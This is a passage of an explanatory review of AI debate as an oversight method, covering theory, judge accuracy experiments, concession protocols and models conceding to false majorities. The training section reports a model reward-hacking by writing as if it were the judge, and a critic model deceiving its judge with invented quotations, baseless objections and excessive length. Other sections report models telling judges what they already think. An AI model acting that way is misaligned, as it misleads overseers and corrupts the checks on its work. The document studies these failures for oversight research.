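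This protocol has two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee covers each question, not just the average over many, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes training harder. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it relies only on people's judgements, without access to how they reach them. Better rules alone therefore won't solve the problem of the 1,000-step proof. Theorists would have to exploit something else, such as Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

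### The judge's time and the judge's mistakes

The judge's workload may be a smaller obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. With 1,024 steps, the judge reads ten bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it, one for the step's result and two for its inputs. For a question a million bits long, about 20 bits are enough. The judge needs so few because the theory assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find the error. It is an open question whether so few bits would be enough with realistic debaters.

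Real judges also make mistakes, and experiments such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measure how often. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a person who questions a single AI model and accepts its claim only if the claim passes a series of checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a true claim with a flawless defence is guaranteed only an 82% chance of passing ten checks, and a 36% chance of passing 50.

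Small claims aren't always easy to judge, either. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and others in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

A judge's mistakes do more damage if the models are learning from the verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier theory mostly assumed that debaters know how the judge decides. In their model, the debaters have to learn this from one verdict at a time. For some problems, a learner would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number is at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the effect of wrong labels is closer to adding to *d* than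 multiplying it.

Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. These problems are a reason to test protocols that let debaters concede, although such specially constructed cases don't show that cooperation is generally better.

A judge can reach the correct verdict in a debate and still be misled about other things. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debater who wins honestly but chooses which true evidence to present, in what order and with what framing. For example, Tom could prove that fines bring books back by citing true cases, all from one housing estate. The chair would reach the right verdict about fines but also come to believe, wrongly, that people on that estate are unusually careless with books. In the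 paper's mathematical model, such effects can be too small to notice in any one round but add up over many. Checking for consistent slants across rounds reduces the problem but gives the judge more work, and Holland and colleagues tested the check against only one kind of slant.

### Which stalls remain

Debate protocols deal well with several of the problems that keep people arguing. The argument can't drift, because a debater who changes the subject loses. Debaters gain nothing by repeating themselves, because each round moves to a smaller claim and the debate has either a fixed length or a penalty for continuing. Debates also have a judge from the start, whereas about a third of the Wikipedia disputes that editors opened to the whole community went stale.

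Conflicts over values are harder to resolve. A debate about quotas might narrow to whether a group can have a moral claim to compensation. That question is short enough for any judge to answer, but no smaller claim would settle it, and two judges could give opposite answers. The theory doesn't reveal this problem because it treats human judgement as the standard of correctness.

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post argued that in most heated disputes, people hold nearly self-consistent worldviews, so they can justify rejecting any step in an opponent's proof by appealing to another of their beliefs. AI debate can still produce a verdict in these disputes, but the verdict will depend on the judge's worldview.

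Debaters also can't settle a question if the evidence is unavailable. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns events decades away, so a debate could identify a crux that the judge has no way to check.

Other disputes, such as the one between the forecasters of AI risk, rest on many separate judgements and do not decompose well. If Alice's argument depends on all of those judgements being right, it is so sensitive that one error may lose her the debate even if her conclusion is true. If she relies on only a few, she leaves out most of her reasons. The library committee would make a similar mistake if it debated only whether books come back as promptly without a fine, because Tom also thinks that fines are fair.

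## Experiments in which AI models debate before a judge

Theory can identify when an honest debater should win, but only experiments can show whether real judges pick the right side. In most of these experiments, researchers choose questions with known answers and assign one AI model to argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The rules don't let the debaters agree. The researchers then count how often the judge chooses correctly.

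### Stories the judge can't read

The early experiments, whose design Julian Michael explains in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, tested reading comprehension. The debaters have read a short story and can quote from it, but the judge never sees the story. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. In consultancy, the adviser argues for the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would also score 50%.

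In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate between people did not help human judges. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024 Khan, Hughes and colleagues found clear gains with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters argued for three rounds about hard questions on science fiction stories.

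| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, but less accurate when they heard from a consultant instead.

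However, software marked which quotations really came from the story, so debate may have helped mainly by giving reliable evidence to a judge who had none. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, and found that it gave AI judges little or no advantage over answering alone. This is a problem for oversight, because someone may see every line of an AI system's code and still not know whether it works.

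### Judges who already have a view

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. Debates about a story the judge has never seen can't test this, because the judge has no opinion about it yet. The study's 507 human judges considered ten scientific and technological developments that few people follow closely. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and then gave up. The researchers first asked the judges about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges held the wrong general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

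Of the 92 people who watched a debate and judged the question debated, 38 (41.3%) were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) were right after it. This gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Of the 80 who questioned a consultant instead, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards.

The way individual judges changed their answers is evidence that debate did more than confuse them into guessing. Guessing alone could have raised the debate group's accuracy, since it started below 50%. But of the 54 judges in that group who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than in the debate group.

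Even so, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With groups this small, the difference between final scores of 57.6% and 48.8% could easily be chance, so the case for debate over consultancy depends on how people changed their answers. It is also unclear whether the correction carries over to related questions. Another 89 judges saw one debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the margin of error ran from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

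*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people have stronger opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed claims about the disease, for example that homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. The AI advisers could consult scientific sources, but the judges could not. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after the AI advice.

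| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper's headline gain of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, and about half of it arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer against a mainstream judge who had been right, the judge switched to the wrong answer about 60% of the time. Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead over consultancy was not statistically significant. The 68 judges completed 896 sessions between them, so the sessions are not independent.

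Encouragingly, both groups of judges moved towards the truth despite their opposing views of the pandemic. But the groups were almost equally accurate at the start, so those general views evidently didn't determine their answers to these specific claims. Debate may help people less when their wider beliefs clearly favour the wrong answer.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests why relying on a single adviser is risky. When people had little confidence in their own view, AI models persuaded them of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also gave AI persuaders less of an advantage than it gave human ones. A wrong adviser can do the most harm when people are unsure, which is also when they tend to ask for advice.

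### Voting and discussion

Several judges may do better than one. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested this by sorting 216 of its judges into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the best result for people in the study.

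Both gains were statistically significant, but weighted voting beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72. The groups never met, because the researchers assembled them afterwards from people in the other parts of the experiment, so this is a reanalysis of existing data.

Real discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. Of 127 people who read a debate and then talked it over in small groups, 63.0% were right before talking and 62.2% after, though they became more confident. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. The groups that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower did benefit from talking, perhaps because their members knew different things, whereas these judges had all just read the same debate.

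Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. Researchers gave each judge a right or wrong general belief in its instructions, then had panels of three or seven judges discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When these panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Both results were statistically significant, and the drop in accuracy is a clear case of premature agreement.

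Being right did not protect a minority. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched sides.

| Panel | Right judges who switched | Wrong judges who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

This pattern is less certain than judges' tendency to side with the majority. In the panels of three copies, judges who were right gave way more often than judges who were wrong, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the judges' confidence. The difference between uniform and varied panels was significant only with seven judges. The judges in varied panels differed in both their underlying models and their invented personalities, so either could explain the improvement.

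*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) examined a panel of seven AI judges. With one judge excluded because its answers were often unreadable, the panel was unanimous in 55% of cases before any discussion and in 95% after one round, but its accuracy barely changed. Nearly all the judges who switched moved towards the majority they could see. However, about four fifths of the rise in unanimity also occurred when judges reconsidered alone, so social pressure was not the main cause. Whatever the cause, an overseer loses useful information when the disagreement disappears, because a split panel is a sign that the verdict may be wrong.

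### When AI judges benefit

Debates about science and technology had mixed effects on the accuracy of single AI judges without planted beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other large models didn't change significantly. All three small open models got worse, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could add little.

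Planted beliefs made the results harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but with Claude Sonnet 4, debate seemed to reinforce the judges' existing views, whether right or wrong. Judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a judge that kept its wrong answer may have been following instructions.

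In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a rule that predicts when debate will help. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic puzzle, a second model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most debate experiments, neither debater had to argue against its own assessment. In three of five pairings of debaters and judge, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than when it heard only the model that wrote the solution. Debate had no effect in the other two pairings.

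In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, one of these judges did its own checking in at least 67% of those it reached without a critic, but in no more than 31% of those it reached with one.

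Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, especially as the three successes also involved the most capable models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems in a June 2026 update and described the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. If that is right, debate can't make up for a judge too weak to follow it.

### Debate as a training signal

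The original proposal was to train models through debate, with the judge's verdicts as rewards. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence that such training makes judges more accurate. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at its task. If the judge accepts a wrong solution, the model is rewarded despite the flaw. Elasky and colleagues found that debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points in the three pairings where it helped.

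Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went on to train a model in this way. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash solved mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In ordinary training, the model's rewards rose while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, it had learned to write comments as if it were the judge in about 90% of its solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak of ordinary training.

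The peak was only two points higher. Accuracy also didn't collapse afterwards, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

However, the critic did not become honest. Early in training it often admitted that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to. Without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at great length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. In other recent training experiments, with smaller models and easier problems, solutions also became more accurate while the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections. Developers might tolerate a dishonest critic if only the solutions matter, but they would also be training a model to deceive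 whoever checks its work.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitates training with less computation by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those the judge rates highest. On some tasks, selecting more strongly for high ratings made the solutions less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting for the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, and selecting from existing answers can't produce tricks that a model would learn only through long training.

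### Do more rounds help?

Most experiments use a fixed number of rounds, usually three, but a few compare different lengths. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested safety evaluation by having AI models debate before an AI judge. The table gives the judge's agreement with the correct labels, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa).

| Rounds of debate | Agreement | Change |
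|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | |
| 1 | 0.696 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 0.714 | +0.019 |
| 3 | 0.733 | +0.019 |
| 4 | 0.726 | −0.007 |
| 5 | 0.722 | −0.004 |

Other experiments with judges also found that most of the benefit came from the first criticism. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the opening statements in their successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict at least 94% of the time. Kenton and colleagues found that letting the solver reply to the critic helped only when they weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a reply improved accuracy on programming and logic puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

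The curve is similar when models exchange arguments and can revise their own answers. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tested models on optimisation problems, and on one set their accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.3% in the first round. Later rounds mostly added little, and on another set accuracy fell by about one percentage point between the second and third rounds. In *When Order Matters* (2026), most of the gain on 50 difficult science questions came by the fourth round. Two models discussing cultural norms in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) did best after a single round. In longer discussions, one of them became less accurate, mainly because it fell into "dead loops" in which the discussion stopped progressing.

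Persuasion also becomes rarer in long exchanges on ChangeMyView, but the most persuadable posters may already have left by then. In these experiments, researchers can run the same questions at every length, so no questions drop out. We would expect a steep rise followed by a plateau if the first round corrects most of the mistakes that debate can correct. In the example of 100 posters, none of whom hardened, the total has much the same shape.

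But that process could never make the total fall. If accuracy really drops after the third round, the later rounds must be turning some right verdicts into wrong ones. The drops so far are only about a point, so they may be noise.

The plateau also leaves open whether long debates can be useful. Each round of the prime-counting debate narrowed the dispute, whereas the extra rounds in these experiments mostly gave the models another chance to argue about the whole question. It's also unclear how people would respond to longer debates. Among the studies that varied length, only Parrish's used human judges, and it tried just one and two turns, neither of which helped. The others used AI judges or none.

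### Speaking last and arguing sincerely

The second speaker in a debate can answer the first, but nobody answers the second speaker's final point. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that an AI judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models. Researchers can avoid this bias by having both sides write at the same time and showing the judge each debate in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did. The training game that Kenton and colleagues used most gives the critic the last word, which may have helped the critic dominate.

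*When Order Matters* reports the opposite bias, towards the first speaker, in debates where the models take turns and may change their answers. One possible reason for the difference is that judges remember the point nobody replied to, while debaters shift towards an answer that another debater has already given.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models for their opinions on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, and kept the 145 questions that the models answered consistently. All four models won more often when they defended their own opinion. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model had favoured, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

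Experiments that assign sides are harder to interpret because developers train models to be honest. A model that has to defend a falsehood may argue for it badly, which may explain some of the honest side's advantage. A model that sincerely believed the falsehood, or had learned to deceive well, wouldn't have this handicap. The debates were also short and covered questions whose answers the researchers could check, so they barely tested obfuscated arguments.

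### Questions with no agreed answer

Nearly all these experiments use questions with an answer key, because researchers need one to calculate the judge's accuracy. The disputes that stall for longest often have no answer key. If two models debated whether the library should charge fines, for example, a researcher could record which side the judge chose but couldn't score that choice as correct or incorrect.

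The moral dilemmas are the main exception. When different models debated the same dilemma repeatedly, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. That side may usually have had the better case, or the judge may have made up its mind before the debate, which is how Carro and colleagues interpret the result. Without an answer key, we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

None of these experiments measured whether debate produces meta-agreement, which is agreement about what considerations a decision depends on. Researchers could test this using judges with opposing values. For example, Ines and Tom could each list the considerations they think a decision about fines depends on, before and after watching the same debate. If their lists became more alike, the debate would have produced meta-agreement.

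Rewarding a model for winning debates about values might also teach it to tell judges what they already think. Carro and colleagues told models about a judge who would probably disagree with them, then let the models choose which side to defend. The models often argued for the judge's opinion instead of their own, but they rarely argued against their own opinion when they knew nothing about the judge.

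## Experiments in which AI models may concede

In most of the debates described so far, a model assigned the wrong answer had to defend it to the end. Researchers have also tried letting models concede. Two models that can concede may agree on an answer before the question reaches the judge, but that answer may be wrong.

### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, adapted ideas from human mediation and double crux into a protocol for overseeing AI:

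1. Two models answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning. The protocol continues only if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points where they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and says how confident it is.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until they agree, for up to five turns.
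5. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and gives the final answer. It may overrule an agreement.

The second step is to search for the crux. In one example, the models had to give an intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, but its calculation was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. One crux is whether that calculation uses all four numbers, which even a weak judge can check. However, the instructions don't require the models to confirm that settling a conflict would change their answer, which people are meant to do in double crux.

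An exchange can end in agreement on the truth, agreement on an error, or no agreement. Let *T* be the share of questions that end in agreement on the truth and *D* the share that end without agreement. The judge accepts an agreed answer with probability *a*. If there is no agreement, the judge picks one of the two answers with probability *c*, and that answer is right with probability *q*. Then

accuracy ≈ *a* × *T* + *c* × *q* × *D*.

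The judge is right when it accepts a correct conclusion that both sides agree on, or picks the right side of a continuing dispute. Agreement on an error adds almost nothing to the judge's accuracy.

Suppose 60% of questions end in agreement on the truth, 30% in agreement on an error and 10% without agreement. The judge accepts 99% of agreements, always picks a side in a dispute, and picks the right one 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.99 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 65.4%. If the models had to keep their assigned sides, every question would end without agreement and the same judge would score 60%. A judge who picked the right side 80% of the time would score 67.4% if the models could concede and 80% if they could not. In this example, letting the models concede helps only if the judge would pick the right side less than 66% of the time.

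### What the experiment found

Jiang and colleagues used 620 hard questions from the benchmarks GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. On each question, exactly one of the two advising models was right at the start. The judges were the small models GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
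| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who don't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser, without a judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of benchmark, judge and advisers. But debate was a weak baseline, since picking one of the two answers at random would have scored 50%. Always trusting the better adviser would have scored higher than either method. Claude and Kimi were the better advisers on all three benchmarks, so an overseer could have identified the better adviser from a few questions with known answers.

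A second test supports the protocol more strongly. The researchers selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, which made trusting one of them no better than guessing. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations and its results averaged about 59%, so the discussion itself seems to have helped.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, overruled only 2 of 607 agreements, although more than a third of its verdicts were wrong. When the researchers compared stronger and weaker judges, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by about 3 points with the others, as the formula would suggest.

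### If a model is dishonest

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest model would make debate and Disagreement Resolution similarly vulnerable, but their formula suggests that Disagreement Resolution could suffer more. Suppose a dishonest model defends a wrong answer and never concedes, so the two models can't agree on the right one. If the honest model concedes in 40% of cases, a judge who picks the right side in 60% of the remaining disputes will be right on only 36% of questions. In a debate with fixed sides, the honest model can't concede, so the same judge will be right on 60%.

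The researchers also instructed models to seek agreement, or selected their most persuasive arguments, and accuracy on GPQA stayed between 67% and 71%. Neither change gave a model the aim of misleading the judge. Two models that both had this aim could agree at once. Rewarding debaters for defeating each other is meant to prevent this.

### Do models stall as people do?

Questions without a right answer are a better test of whether models stall, because neither side can end the argument by finding a mistake. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model discuss dilemmas and survey questions for ten rounds. They gave the copies opposing personas, but the copies often agreed from the start.

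| Model | Began in disagreement | Of these, still disagreed at the end | Changes of answer per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 42.5% | 18.4% | 2.48 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.6% | 25.1% | 1.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 22.3% | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 69.2% | 60.9% | 0.26 |

Most disputes ended in agreement, except those between copies of Gemma, which held out. Copies of Ministral conceded too readily. In 48% of their disputes, both changed their answers in the same round at least once, which leaves a disagreeing pair still disagreeing, with their sides swapped. Every model was told not to repeat arguments and that it was good to revise a view when the other side had strong arguments. People in an ordinary quarrel receive no such instructions, so these figures may understate how often models would loop without them.

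A simple model described the overall trend fairly well, with an average error of 7 percentage points. It assumes that a disagreeing pair has a fixed chance of agreeing in each round, and that an agreeing pair has a fixed chance of disagreeing again. If those chances are 30% and 10%, and all pairs start out disagreeing, then 30% agree after one round, 48% after two and 59% after three, and the share levels off at 75%. The curve flattens because new disagreements eventually balance new agreements, even though disagreeing pairs remain just as likely to agree in the next round. A plateau in a group's average therefore doesn't show that individual arguments have stalled.

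Whether two models move closer together also depends on which models are paired. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 conversations of 20 rounds about the causes of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and pairing each model with itself and with the other. They assigned a stance to only one participant in each conversation. Only 47.3% of the conversations ended with the participants' ratings closer together. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average gap between ratings shrank by 1.26 points between two copies of Luna and didn't clearly change between two copies of Gemini. When the models differed, the gap grew by 0.70 or 0.83 points, depending on which model had the assigned stance.

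Yet the participants accepted each other's latest argument in roughly nine turns out of ten. By the last three rounds, 79.6% of those without an assigned stance and 70.0% of those with one had stopped changing their ratings, so most had stalled despite these concessions. Tom could likewise grant most of Ines's points about library fines and still vote to keep the fines. The result comes from one topic and two models, so it doesn't show that different models generally drift apart.

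Researchers can also set an agent's stubbornness directly. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) built agents with one setting for how much weight new arguments receive and another for how much weight the initial ones keep. Suppose an agent starts with five arguments for a proposal and then hears five against it, all of strength 0.8 out of 1. Under their formula, on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (in favour), an agent with the "stubborn" settings moves from 0.84 to 0.78, and one with the "open-minded" settings moves from 0.35 to −0.31.

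Two open-minded agents moved closer together in conversation, an open-minded agent moved towards a stubborn one, and two stubborn agents kept more of their disagreement. In a separate comparison over 15 rounds, opponents who started 1.5 points apart finished 0.53 apart with the Belief Engine and 1.12 apart when a prompt simply asked them to reconsider. The researchers chose the rule that moves the agents, so these results are evidence about the rule and not about how models naturally argue. They also applied the rule to records of 2,495 people in online discussions, 1,379 of whom had not changed their opinion at all. A simulation with only open-minded agents would therefore greatly overstate how often people converge.

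### Discussion or a simple vote

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually without a separate judge. They could instead answer separately and take a vote, which takes less compute.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) proposes that a model's expected chance of being right stays the same from one round to the next, because some models correct their errors while others change to wrong answers, and the two effects cancel out. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy between the first and fifth rounds rose slightly on common-sense questions, from 82.3% to 83.4%. It fell on school mathematics, from 77.4% to 72.9%, and on formal logic, from 49.4% to 40.5%. These drops suggest that discussion can make models less accurate.

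In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model either talk to each other or reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. Discussion beat a majority vote on the copies' first answers by about one percentage point for two models and by less, possibly nothing, for a third. But it also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than reconsidering alone did.

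A vote among AI models, like one among a panel of judges, helps only if the voters make different mistakes. Batra and colleagues calculated that after a long discussion, three copies of a model were nearly equivalent to one independent voter. An overseer would therefore learn hardly more from their unanimity than from one copy's answer.

*Stay Focused* (2025) measured how often discussions between models drifted from the original problem in ways that harmed the result. This happened in 76–89% of cases on open-ended writing tasks and in 7–21% on highly complex tasks. Eight experts read 170 debates that had drifted and found that the most common problem was lack of progress, in 35% of them, followed by poor feedback and lack of clarity. So models do stall in a recognisable way, at least when no rule requires each turn to narrow the dispute.

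### Giving way and being persuaded

Premature agreement was the more common worry in these experiments. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and by the third round they had unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 469 (23.9%). *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classified 2,677 records in which a group had reached its decision badly. In 1,913, the agents agreed too early, most often because they took one another's agreement as evidence.

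Agreement on a wrong answer isn't always premature in this sense, because someone can be persuaded by a good argument for a false conclusion. Someone can also give way for no reason to a person who happens to be right. We can rarely tell from a single transcript whether a model was persuaded or just gave way, but we can test for this across many questions with known answers. If models concede because of the arguments, they should give up wrong answers more often than right ones. Jiang and colleagues report how often each adviser kept or changed its answer during a dispute, so we can calculate both rates.

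| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether or not it was right, so its concessions were almost no help in telling which answer was correct. Kimi's concessions were much more informative. The test is imperfect because a model may already be less sure of its wrong answers and drop them more readily without weighing any argument. Researchers could check this by showing the model the other answer without the reasoning. For questions without a right answer, they could swap the two models' starting positions and repeat the discussion. If the arguments decide the outcome, the same position should usually win both times.

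*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varied how positively the agents related to one another. More positive relations raised the share of disputed questions that ended in unanimous error from 11.2% to 32.0%, but had no clear effect on how often a group corrected a wrong majority. This is what one would expect if the agents were conceding out of friendliness.

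To study when models change their answers, Batra and colleagues made them answer after reading other models' messages but before writing any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B had already made 65.4% of its answer changes by this point, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning it wrote afterwards therefore seems to have justified a decision it had already made. The other models' arguments may still have persuaded it, since it had just read them and they generally influenced it more than those models' answers alone did.

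In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of models that gave in. They asked, for example, for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had three scripted participants all answer "Rome". Depending on the model, between 8% and 90% of correct answers changed to the false one. In three of the four models, when the model gave in, its internal activity still pointed to the unspoken premise, "Spain", more than to an unrelated country. These models had changed their answer without fully replacing the fact behind it. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, because a model could work out "Spain" afresh from the question.

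A model's refusal to concede can be just as poorly grounded as a concession. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on only 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer, but on 89% when the researchers hid that answer. Its resistance seems to have come more from seeing what it had said than from what it knew. Simhi and colleagues found something related: models said they agreed before their internal activity came to resemble that of pairs that had agreed from the start.

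### When people argue with a model

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues found that people gave way much less than GPT-4o did. They gave each of 266 people a controversial topic, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement against their view. The others argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposite side.

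On a five-point scale, people's opinions moved by an average of 0.87 points after an ordinary conversation and 0.75 after reading the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o moved by 1.19 points, and by 1.48 when it had personal information about its opponent. In the ordinary conversations, the gap between person and model fell from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the model moved. Logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories each shifted the model's stance about 40% of the time. Participants noticed only part of the shift, so someone could mistake the model's concessions for independent support.

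The share of turns in which people or the model changed stance fell towards zero as the conversations went on. It fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the model, and from the 21st turn onwards both usually kept their stance. Selection could explain this apparent stall, because people could finish after five messages and the late turns come only from those who chose to continue. They may have been more stubborn from the start, as may the posters who remain in long ChangeMyView exchanges. The model may also have changed stance less often because it had already moved most of the way it was going to.

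### Fixed sides or free ones

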